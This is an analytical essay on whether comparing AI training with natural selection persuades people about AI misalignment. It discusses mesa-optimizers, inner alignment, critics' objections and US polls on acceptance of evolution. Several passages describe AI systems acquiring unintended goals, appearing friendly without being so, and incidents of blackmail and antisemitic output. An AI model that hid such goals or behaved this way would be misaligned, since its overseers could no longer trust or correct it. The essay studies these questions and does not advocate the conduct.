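# Whether the natural selection analogy helps or hinders persuasion about AI misalignment

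## The argument from human evolution to AI misalignment

AI misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Several people who warn about it, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain it by comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people today use contraception, eat calorie-free sweeteners and seldom think about spreading their genes. Selection for reproduction produced creatures that want other things. In the same way, a company that trains an AI to be helpful may end up with an AI that wants something else. This argument, called the evolution analogy, compares gradient descent with natural selection, so readers need a rough idea of both to judge it.

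### How developers train an AI model

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. As AI Frontiers explained in its *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a digest of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the weights start out random and the first outputs are useless. An automated procedure then feeds the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become intelligent.

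The procedure is gradient descent. For each weight it calculates a slope, which is how fast the model's error would grow if that weight were a little larger, and applies a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose that raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002. The slope is then 2, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 lowers the weight by 0.02. Developers can use the same method to reward answers that people approve of, which moves the weights towards whatever produces approval.

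The analogy depends on the fact that training scores an AI only on its outputs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an AI that wants to reach doors earns the same reward as one that wants to reach red things, and nothing in training favours the first over the second. The difference shows only in a later maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

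### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions that natural selection requires: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. *The Evolution of Altruism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a gene's-eye description of selection as occurring when a variant of a gene alters a trait in a way that makes the variant more common in the next generation. Nobody sets a target for this process, so phrases such as "evolution wanted us to reproduce" are shorthand for a long record of which organisms had descendants.

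Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread, counting copies carried by relatives. Counting only an organism's own offspring would leave out too much. *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) starts from species in which some members do not reproduce, such as ants. Worker ants can still spread their genes by helping relatives that carry copies. A full sister counts for one half, since any variation in a person's genome has a 50% chance of appearing in hers. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, *rb > c*, selection favours helping a relative when the benefit *b*, multiplied by the relatedness *r*, exceeds the cost *c*. For example, giving up one child so that a sister can raise three more meets this condition, because ½ × 3 is more than 1.

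Hardly anybody makes decisions by this arithmetic, and the analogy begins there.

### The premises and the mapping

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Over human ancestry, natural selection favoured traits to the extent that they raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless do not want inclusive genetic fitness as such. They want food, sex, company, status and children, which went along with fitness in the conditions their ancestors lived in.
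3. When conditions changed, and people could get those things without the fitness, many of them did.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: it keeps whatever performs well outwardly and does not write a chosen goal into the system.
5. Therefore a trained AI may come to want things that merely went along with high scores in training, and in new conditions it may pursue them against its makers' intentions.

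| Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training objective (what earns a good score) |
| The human brain | The trained network |
| Desires for sugar, sex, status | The AI's goals |
| Ancestral conditions | Training examples and tests |
| Contraception, calorie-free sweetener | The AI's behaviour in new conditions |

The desires in the fourth row are proxy goals, things that went along with success and came to be wanted for themselves. Hubinger and colleagues help explain the second premise by pointing out that a child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Reacting to pain is quicker than working this out. Early humans also lacked the necessary knowledge, since nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic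 fitness before the twentieth century. Gaining that knowledge did not change what people wanted. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular account of the subject, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that a person can know why the sex drive exists and still use the Pill. Similarly, an AI system could understand exactly what its makers intended and still not care about it. Readers who assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would "realise" what was meant are missing this step.

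Alexander, who wants children himself, answered the objection that many people do by distinguishing that desire from wanting one's genes to be as common as possible. A man who wanted the latter would donate to hundreds of sperm banks. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares proposed a harsher test, asking whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by a being that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who truly wanted genetic fitness would accept. The second premise is therefore compatible with people wanting and loving their children, but many parents will think it false if a text supports it only by pointing out that some people choose not to have any.

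Most of the technical dispute is about the fourth premise. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves described gradient descent and natural selection as blind adjustment of inner parts to produce outward behaviour, and then listed large differences between them. The main one is that gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, while selection has to work through a small genome. The analogy also applies only to systems that pursue something, a condition left implicit in the third row of the table. Plants have undergone as much selection as people and have no goals, and a trained network could likewise be a mass of habits without goals.

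Writers draw conclusions of different strengths from the analogy. Some conclude only that an AI's goals may diverge from what it was trained for, and human evolution, as one real case of divergence, is enough to show that this can happen. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that developers will "almost certainly" fail to give AIs drives that stay compatible with human well-being outside training. A single case cannot establish that claim without further argument about how many possible goals there are and how few of them would suit humans.

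The analogy also covers only one way training can go wrong. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished outer alignment, which is choosing a training objective that captures what the makers intend, from inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to adopt that objective. Contraception illustrates inner misalignment, whereas the story of the genie who grants a badly worded wish illustrates outer misalignment. A text that presents both as examples of the same problem will confuse a careful reader.

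### From 2007 to 2025

The biological half of the argument comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as "fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky took up the phrase in November 2007 in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. The same taste buds that once steered people to scarce sugar and fat now steer them to ice cream. A companion essay of the same period, *Thou Art Godshatter*, argues that humans invented condoms because selection had given them many short-range desires long before any brain could reason about reproduction. Once people could plan, they planned how to get what they already wanted. Both essays are about human nature, and neither mentions artificial intelligence.

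Hubinger and colleagues explicitly applied the analogy to machine learning in a 2019 paper. They called the training process a "base optimizer" and a trained system that itself pursues goals a "mesa-optimizer". They used evolution and the brain to illustrate the two terms, and gave the decision not to have children as a possible case of the brain's goals diverging from what evolution selects for. In a footnote, they said that they did not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny and offered it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They based their case for worry on arguments about training itself.

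Alexander's retelling in April 2022 brought the comparison to a general readership, with the ancestral world as the training environment and the Pill as the new condition. Hubinger and colleagues had presented the comparison with an apology, but Yudkowsky used it as a warning in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe that MIRI hosts on its site. He treated human evolution as evidence and not just illustration, calling it "the only case we know about" in which such a process had produced general intelligence.

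*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, brings the analogy to its largest audience so far in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Food is a prominent example there. People who enjoyed sugar found more energy and survived, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but nourishes nobody. The chapter also uses the peacock's tail as an example of a trait that no one would have predicted from the basic rules of selection. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used Oreos and Doritos. Food makes the same logical point as contraception, and a speaker can use it with an audience that has religious or moral views about birth control. But the food examples still assume that humans evolved, so a listener who denies this will object to them too.

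### Three other arguments from evolution

Audiences encounter the evolution analogy mixed with other arguments that mention evolution, sometimes in the same paragraph. These arguments have different premises, but a listener who rejects one argument may think the whole case for AI misalignment has failed.

One concerns speed. Humans went from stone tools to Moon landings in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, without further selection for rocket engineers, so, the argument goes, AI abilities may also jump. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), called this expected jump a "sharp left turn". Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) summarised the reasoning and rejected it, arguing that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Speed and goals are separate questions, since an AI could acquire unintended goals while improving slowly,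 or improve suddenly and keep the goals its makers wanted. But Soares deliberately joined the two, predicting that abilities would carry over to new situations while good behaviour would not, and used condoms as an example. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* also joins them, describing contraception as part of a burst of technology late in human history. A reader of either text could easily take the jump to be part of the analogy.

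A second argument concerns competition. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems will themselves be subject to selection, rather than comparing training with selection. Hendrycks's reason is that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions: they vary, new versions resemble old ones, and companies copy the successful ones. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to win business and spread. In this argument, "selfish" describes behaviour that helps a system propagate, and requires no selfish intention. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, also distinguishes this family of arguments from those that derive self-preservation from an AI's having goals at all.

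Hendrycks's argument and the evolution analogy can both be true, though they can sound contradictory. Hendrycks expects AIs to behave as though they were maximising their own fitness, while the analogy relies on the fact that humans clearly don't maximise theirs. Hendrycks is talking about which systems become common in a market, whereas the analogy is about what a single training process puts inside a system. A speaker who uses both in one talk without explaining this difference invites listeners to ask whether the two conflict.

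Another argument is that a smarter species displaces a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Soares point to orangutans, whose forests people destroy for the land even though most people wish the animals well. This argument is about power, and their book covers who would win in a separate chapter, "We'd Lose", which has its own page of resources. The comparison doesn't depend on where humans came from, so someone who believes that God created people and orangutans separately can still see what has happened to the forests. But it doesn't show that an AI's goals would conflict with human ones, which is what the evolution analogy is meant to show.

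### What it would mean to persuade

Saying that the analogy "works" could mean that it achieves any of five results. The most basic is understanding, where the reader can restate the claim correctly as "training may produce goals that nobody intended", and not as "computers will evolve" or "AI will hate us". Belief goes further, because the reader comes to think the claim is true, or at least more probable than before. The third result is priority, where the reader ranks misalignment as important compared with jobs, wars, hospitals and other concerns. The fourth is support for a specific policy, such as mandatory safety testing or a halt to the most advanced training. The fifth is trust in the speaker, where the reader judges the speaker to be honest, competent and not contemptuous of people like the reader.

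Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A reader who believes that God created humans in their present form can understand all five steps of the argument and still reject the first. That reader may trust the author less for treating evolution as settled, yet still favour strict laws on AI because of a low opinion of technology companies. A biology teacher might understand the analogy, believe its conclusion, and rank the problem well below climate change. According to AI Frontiers, an early part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to make readers grasp the situation, and the last part is meant to move them to act. The book's fourth chapter could succeed completely as an explanation and still leave a reader opposed to the international halt it proposes.

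## What the analogy can and cannot show about AI

Whether the analogy should change anyone's beliefs depends on the conclusion a text draws from it. Informed critics readily accept one version and reject another, and much of the disagreement comes from texts that shift between the two.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim is that selecting for something need not produce a creature or machine that wants that thing. The strong claim is that AI systems trained by present methods will therefore have goals alien to human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of the strong claim in their book, where they write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to them by the co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, quotes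 this passage.

Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum essay that finds fault with nearly every other part of the analogy, accepts that human evolution supports the weak claim. But an informed listener may never have doubted it. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir labours to prove that a training process does not automatically produce a system that pursues its reward. The optimist Simplicia agrees that it would be silly to think otherwise, and remains as optimistic as before. The weak claim has more effect on a listener who thinks that rewarding an AI for good behaviour simply makes it good.

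To get from there to the strong claim, a text must also show that AI training resembles natural selection closely enough for the same thing to happen, that the resulting goals would be far from human ones, and that developers could not see this coming and correct it. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much one past case adds. Suppose someone has no idea how often such processes produce diverging goals, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* divergences in *n* cases, the rule gives the probability that the next case will diverge as

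(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Observing one divergence in one case raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still far short of "almost certainly". The estimate also assumes that AI training and natural selection belong to the same class of processes, and most of the objections dispute that assumption.

### Evolution shaped a learner

Natural selection shaped adult brains only indirectly. It changed genes, which built an infant's brain with certain drives and an ability to learn, and the child then learned a language and developed eating habits and opinions. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the same weights that later produce the AI's answers.

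The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined this difference in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work.) Byrnes split the analogy into three ingredients. First, an automated outer process searches for an inner program. Second, the outer process does most of the design work, and humans have to figure out how the result operates. Third, the inner program is intelligent without further help from the search, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes expected AGI to be developed in a way that lacked at least one of the three.

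His reasons came from engineering. The people who built flying machines did not breed them; they studied wings and aerodynamics and tested designs. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms. Automated search suits programs that are cheap to run but too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm is expensive to run and rests on a few simple principles, so human designers have the advantage. Byrnes therefore preferred this mapping:

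| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code engineers write to train and run the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

This comparison has no row for evolution because engineers fill its role. Byrnes acknowledged an exception in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could learn in a limited sense from the text in its prompt, although nobody had programmed that ability by hand. He doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. Developers have since built far more capable models by extending the same kind of training, so the exception deserves more weight now than when he wrote.

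*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) applied the same difference to goals. Every brain learns from the beginning in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are the products of different training runs. The usual telling instead treats them as one system that was trained in ancestral conditions and went astray in modern ones. If a company trained one model on French and a fresh copy on Japanese, the fact that the second model spoke Japanese would not mean that the first had gone wrong.

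Pope compared evolution to a carmaker run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. The only lesson for other carmakers is not to fit landmines. To repeat what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose rewards make no reference to human values, give it billions of times more learning than the outer process, and never intervene.

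Defenders of the analogy can answer by comparing drives instead of whole minds. Each person's brain is new, but genes still build a taste for sweetness much as they did 100,000 years ago. Selection shaped that taste, but in modern conditions it leads people to sucralose and no longer does what it used to do. Direct control over an AI's weights also does not give direct control over its goals. In the maze that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, gradient descent can change any weight but still has no basis for favouring an AI that seeks doors over one that seeks red things. Byrnes expected "very difficult inner alignment problems" under both mappings, and later retold the story with a deliberate designer in evolution's place.

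In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia answers that developers can give far more guidance than selection could. Selection depended only on which genes spread, while a developer can supply billions of examples of the exact output wanted, and can add blue doors to the maze. Doomimir replies that the results look good because training selected them for looking good, and that ancestral humans would also have seemed to be pursuing fitness. They disagree about whether enough examples determine a system's goals or only its behaviour on similar examples, a question that can be settled only by studying neural networks.

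### The size of the difference

Pope put a number on how much more learning happens inside a lifetime than between generations. Assume that a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considered conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Pope estimated that the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. Before humans had much culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the learner died. If people now pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, though Pope suspected that a brain update is worth more. These assumptions were chosen to show the scale of the difference, and halving or doubling them would not change the conclusion.

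The size of the genome limits how much information natural selection could accumulate about building humans. Yudkowsky and Soares give the figures in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Among our hominid ancestors, selection accumulated only a handful of bits per generation.

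The number of updates and the size of a file are different quantities, so their ratio is meaningless. But suppose, for illustration, that each brain update stored one bit. A person would then store 150 megabytes by age 20, a fifth of the size of the genome, while selection added a few bits. The AI model Llama 3.1 405B, released by Meta in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is over a thousand times the size of the genome, although storage space is only an upper limit on what a model has learned.

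*The Evolution Argument Sucks* says it is plainly impossible for DNA to specify an organism that will grow up to want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever its environment. Some arrangement of brain connections would produce such a person, but natural selection had no way to set those connections individually. On this view, we can learn very little from its failure about a process that can set each connection directly.

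In a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw a more pessimistic conclusion from it. They argue that early humans had to look like good friends to survive, and that selection, which had room only for compact solutions, achieved this with genes that made them real friends. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce an AI that talks in a friendly way without being friendly, much as a sober person can predict what a drunk will say. They also concede that AIs learn from human text and artificial tasks rather than from living in a tribe, that biologists can't fully explain how humans came by their values, and that evolution would almost certainly produce something else if it started again from the jellyfish.

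This lesson also weakens their own analogy. If natural selection and AI training differ so much that evolved kindness is no guide to whether an AI will be kind, then humans' indifference to fitness is no guide to how far an AI's goals will stray. The analogy then supports only the weak claim that an AI's goals could stray.

In a footnote, they caution against biological analogies in general. They think it would have been a stretch, even in early 2023, to place language models at the level of a small mammal, a lizard or an insect, because gradient descent is so unlike natural selection. Narrow analogies can help to build intuition, they write, "but we recommend using them with care". A speaker who quotes this advice when introducing the analogy will disarm some of its critics.

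### Fitness as a measure

Another objection is that the first premise, that evolution "optimised humans for fitness", treats fitness as a target, like the score in a game. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examined four definitions of fitness used in biology, including inclusive fitness, and argued that under each of them fitness can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is. Biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

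Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all of them reproduce but only half of the dark ones, and each breeding moth leaves 100 offspring. Pale moths then have an average fitness of 100 and dark moths 50. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the difference in fitness measures how strongly. Birds have selected among England's peppered moths in a similar way. When soot blackened the trees, birds found the pale moths more easily, and dark ones spread. When the air cleared, the pale ones came back. Fitness rose in both periods, although selection favoured opposite colours. Selection can even lower average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and displaces them, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that used to go into fruit.

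If selection never had one fixed target, humans look much less like a failure. Selection favoured liking sweet food, wanting sex, loving children and seeking status, and people still do all four. Simplicia gives the example of a farmer who breeds cows for milk, and says it would be odd to insist that the farmer is really breeding them for fitness. By that standard, selection bred humans to mate, gather food, find allies and avoid disease, and it largely succeeded. This would be mildly hopeful for AI, because people neglect one desire because they have many others, whereas a system that developers trained towards a single steady objective would have fewer distractions.

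Defenders reply that the moths' colour did not change at random. Dark moths spread when darkness kept them alive, and pale moths spread when paleness did, so survival and reproduction explain both changes, which selection for a single colour could not. The breeder, by contrast, picked a colour first, and reproduction followed from that choice. The demands of some AI training also shift. When a program learns the board game Go by playing copies of itself, a trick that beat weak copies stops working against strong ones. The objector can answer that winning stays the goal throughout, whereas a colour that once helped a moth survive later endangers it.

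Neither side disputes the weak claim that desires can outlast the effects that once made them useful. "Selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants" is accurate wording, but biologists are likely to object to "evolution's goal was to maximise fitness". *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also warns against treating DNA as the thing selection spreads. Selection spreads inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal that packed its cells with spare copies of its genome would easily multiply its DNA but gain nothing. Pointing out that nobody cares about DNA molecules therefore does not show that people are indifferent to what selection spreads, and plenty of parents do want to see their own traits in their children.

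### Human numbers

A listener can accept fitness as the target and still deny that humans missed it, as Jacob Cannell did in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Cannell measured success only by the number of copies of the genes, and he scored humans at more than 10,000 if a typical species of great ape scores 1. He treated what people have in mind while eating or having sex as a detail of how the design works. He added that some people do aim at having descendants, as noble families did with their talk of bloodlines. He also argued that if intelligence regularly broke the link with reproduction, there should be ruins left by other intelligent species that stopped having young, and he knew of none.

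One reader answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if their total number of copies falls. The reader imagined a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, while each copy slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. In an example with invented numbers, carriers average 2.2 surviving offspring against 2.0 for the rest while the gene is rare, and 1.1 against 1.0 once it is common. Carriers keep their 10% advantage, so the gene continues to spread as the population shrinks, perhaps to extinction. By this relative measure, people who could raise six children and choose to have two are not doing what selection favours, however many humans there are. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. The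 reader thought selection between species was far too weak to matter here.

Cannell's argument implies that AI systems could have goals of their own and still leave humanity much better off, depending on how many of them share power. In the discussion under *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, a later dialogue on the same dispute, he expected many AIs whose separate quirks would cancel out, leaving their shared concern for humans. He conceded that the comparison fails if one AI suddenly takes over, which he likened to a single medieval person gaining magical power over the world. He put the chance that such a world would still do reasonably well, as measured by genetic fitness, at between 50% and 90%, and called this a high risk of doom.

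Another commenter found the argument circular because human numbers count as a lasting success only if AI does not wipe humans out. Cannell had already made the reverse complaint, that a predicted extinction cannot be evidence for that same prediction. Both complaints are fair, since the record up to now would look the same at the start of a long success and shortly before a collapse. A speaker can agree that humans are numerous and still make the weak claim, which is about what people want.

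### Evidence from AI itself

Barnett and his co-authors also made the broader complaint that the analogy provides no evidence about AI. In the book's main chapter on misalignment, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but effectively no research on whether current training produces alien motives. They agreed that evolution and gradient descent both adjust parameters step by step, but saw little other similarity. They compared natural selection to training one program that then trains a network. It would be unsurprising if that network had quirks that the first program's objective did not reveal, but this would be little evidence about a network that developers train directly. They thought a child's upbringing was a much closer parallel. In their view, "you do get what you train for" in the sense that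 someone raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a passage-by-passage response to that essay, S.K. answers this example with the counterexample of sex outside marriage. Many societies have taught strictly against it, yet many people raised with that teaching have had it anyway. Upbringing seems to predict what people say they believe better than what they do when tempted, which offers little reassurance to people worried about AI.

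The two sides also interpret AI misbehaviour differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents such as a model resorting to blackmail and a chatbot turning antisemitic, and take them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues pointed out that these are rare and recognisably human vices. S.K. countered that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a fixation on spirals, which is hard to trace to any human motive, and added that human drives have led whole nations into atrocities. A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay similarly argued that a single superintelligent human would be dangerous enough. Misalignment only requires goals that the makers did not intend, so a writer can warn about it without calling AI's drives alien.

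Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares regard an AI's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because companies train it until it sounds friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that, by the same logic, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, an idea they called implausible without specific evidence of a plot. Another commenter on the repost defended structural arguments, saying that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable.

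*The Evolution Argument Sucks* explains why even a decent analogy loses value as direct evidence becomes available. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for guessing the toll of the next war. Once a war is under way, almost any direct report from it is more useful. The essay allows that evolution may have belonged in a reasonable guess about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train AI systems and watch what they do in unfamiliar situations. Future systems may behave differently, which is a good reason to be careful about extrapolating from today's. But that does not make evolution a better guide to them, and defending the strong claim still requires evidence from AI.

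### The ice cream example

Yudkowsky long used ice cream to illustrate how hard it is to foresee what a trained mind will want. He argued that nothing in the ancestral world combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does, so nobody who studied early humans could have predicted that people would like it.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, checked the figures for ice cream against those for honey and rendered animal fat, both of which early humans had. Ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Honey is 82% sugar, and rendered animal fat is all fat, so equal parts of the two give 41% sugar and 50% fat. A mixture of 30 parts honey to 70 parts fat has more sugar, fat and salt than ice cream.

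Yudkowsky conceded the point. He thought the analogy survived and had even become more meaningful, since what people prefer turns out to depend on oddities such as being frozen rather than melted. But he admitted it was now "harder to explain to a general audience". He offered men scrolling through pornographic pictures as a substitute, and hoped somebody would think of an example better suited to the public.

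*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the revised version, in which an alien observer predicts that humans will want bear fat with honey and salt flakes. Somebody then made the dish and served it to volunteers. Of the six whose ratings were published, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one scored them equally. Both foods averaged 8.5. The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat and were comparing it with their memory of ice cream, so this proves little about human taste, but it does make the alien's prediction look less implausible. In the comments on *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes*, one reader objected that shops still sell ice cream and not bear fat. Another thought this was also predictable, because anyone feeding millions of people would choose cream from domesticated animals over bear fat, and plant sugar over honey.

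The problem was using sucralose to show that nobody could have predicted the outcome. The example only has to show that a taste for sweetness can persist after it stops being useful, and evidence about Stone Age cooking doesn't undermine that.

### What an informed audience will grant

These exchanges took place mostly on forums where people already think about AI risk, and they are not a survey of experts. Still, critics who disagree about nearly everything else accept the weak claim. They also tend to accept a version that leaves evolution out. As one commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* put it, people can optimise a complicated system until it scores well without learning how it achieves the score, so they can't be confident about how it will behave in new conditions without studying it further. Evolution can then be offered as one illustration, and a listener who rejects it still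 has to answer the argument.

Such an audience will not accept that the human case makes alien goals likely, or that gradient descent and natural selection are similar enough to settle the matter. It may also object to using the analogy even as a teaching aid. According to the same essay, listeners will wrongly feel that they understand how AI works, and speakers treat the comparison as accurate until someone challenges it, then call it a metaphor. The essay offers no better analogy and recommends using none, just as a rocketry teacher must sometimes tell a student that motion in space is unlike anything in daily life.

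In one long forum thread, a commenter asked whether the analogy had ever predicted anything about neural networks apart from doom. Others replied that a model can fit its training examples too closely, as a species can adapt too closely to one niche, and that a network moved to a new task can lose old skills, as animals lose organs they no longer use. The commenter answered that people had noticed these similarities after the fact, and that evolution, as far as the commenter knew, had inspired no working methods in AI, though the brain had. The same person had begun by asking why anyone would choose such a controversial example, even if it were right, when others were available. A speaker addressing machine-learning researchers would struggle to answer that, because the researchers already accept the weak claim and will want to argue about everything else.

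## How many people accept the premise that humans evolved

Few scientists dispute that humans evolved. In *Evolution accepted by a majority of Americans at last*, the National Center for Science Education, a group that defends the teaching of evolution, put acceptance among scientists at more than 98%. The wider public is much more divided. In three recent polls, 17%, 37% and 39% of American adults said that humans did not evolve.

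The highest figure comes from the newest survey, which the polling company Research Co. reported in *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026). It surveyed 1,012 Americans and 1,001 Canadians online from June 4 to 6, 2026. Respondents could say that humans definitely or probably evolved over millions of years, or that God definitely or probably created them in their present form within the last 10,000 years. In the United States, 47% chose evolution and 39% chose creation. In Canada, 62% chose evolution and 20% chose creation. Many Americans were tentative about evolution, with 27% saying humans definitely evolved and 29% saying God definitely created them (Research Co., 2026, US tables).

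That poll had no answer for people who think God guided evolution, but Gallup has offered one since 1982. For its latest published poll, Gallup interviewed 1,024 adults by telephone between May 1 and May 23, 2024. Of these, 34% said humans developed over millions of years with God guiding the process, 24% said they did so with God having no part in it, and 37% took the creationist view (Gallup, 2024).

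The largest survey found the lowest share of creationists. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 36,908 American adults between July 2023 and March 2024, mostly online and on paper. It found that 80% accepted human evolution, and most of those people said God had some role in it.

| US poll | Evolved, God had no part | Evolved, with God's involvement | Did not evolve | Other, unsure or no answer |
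|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2023–24 | 33% | 47% | 17% | 3% |
| Gallup, May 2024 | 24% | 34% | 37% | 5% |
| Research Co., June 2026 | 47% chose evolution; God's role not asked | no such option | 39% | 14% |

### How the choice of answers changes the result

All these polls took place within three years, too short a time for a fifth of the country to change its mind and then change it back, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions.

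In an experiment in April and May 2018, Pew Research Center (2019) randomly gave people one of two versions of its question about human evolution. Half were first asked whether humans had evolved or had always existed in their present form, and only those who chose evolution were then asked about God's role. The other half saw three answers at once, including evolution that God had guided or allowed. In the first group, 31% said humans had always existed in their present form, compared with 18% in the second.

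Acceptance of evolution rose most among religious groups. Among Black Protestants it rose from 41% to 71%, according to The Christian Post's *How many Christians believe in evolution depends on how you ask*. Among white evangelicals it roughly doubled. Christianity Today's *A Poll on Theistic Evolution* reports that, on the three-way question, 58% of white evangelicals chose evolution with God, 4% chose evolution without God and 38% chose no evolution.

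Pew Research Center suggested that some religious people hesitate to endorse evolution on its own because it seems to put them on the secular side of a cultural divide. In 2006, the Center asked half its respondents about their belief in God before asking about evolution, and 50% of that half accepted evolution, compared with 51% of the other. Asking about God first made no real difference to people's answers, but in 2018 letting them choose God and evolution together did.

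The polls may disagree partly because they mention God in different answers. In Pew Research Center's *2023-24 Religious Landscape Study (RLS-III) Final Topline* (2025), the answer for people who reject evolution is that humans have "existed in their present form since the beginning of time", which doesn't mention God. A religious person who wants an answer that gives God a role therefore has to choose evolution. In Research Co.'s question, the same person has to choose creation. But Gallup gives God a role in both an evolution answer and a creation answer, and still finds nearly as many creationists as Research Co., so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

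The share who say God had no part in human evolution is much steadier. Pew Research Center found 33% in 2014 with the two-step question, and 33% in both 2018 and 2023–24 with the three-way question. Pew warns against comparing its 2014 and 2023–24 surveys directly, because the method changed along with the wording. Still, the pattern suggests that rewording the question mostly moves religious people between creation and guided evolution. Other wording changes also affect the answers, such as adding the phrase "according to the theory of evolution".

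Acceptance of evolution also depends on whether the question mentions humans or animals. In a 2013 experiment, 27% of white evangelicals said that "humans and other living things" had evolved, while 41% said so of "animals and other living things". A speaker who uses an animal example instead of a human one might therefore meet a little less resistance from this group, though most of them rejected both statements. White mainline Protestants showed the opposite pattern, with 78% accepting evolution for humans and 66% for animals, which is hard to explain as a considered view of biology.

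Following one question over time is a safer way to see whether opinion has changed. Since 1985, researchers have asked Americans whether they agree that "Human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals." The University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research (2021) reported that agreement rose from 40% to 54% over the decade to 2019, after more than twenty years of near-even division. The National Center for Science Education reports that 52% accepted the statement and 36% rejected it in 2020. Gallup has recorded a slower decline in the creationist view, from 44% in 1982 to 37% in 2024, while the share who say God had no part rose from 9% to 24%. Acceptance has grown, but the jump from about 60% in Pew's older surveys to 80% in its newest one does not measure by how much.

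### Religion, party, education and age

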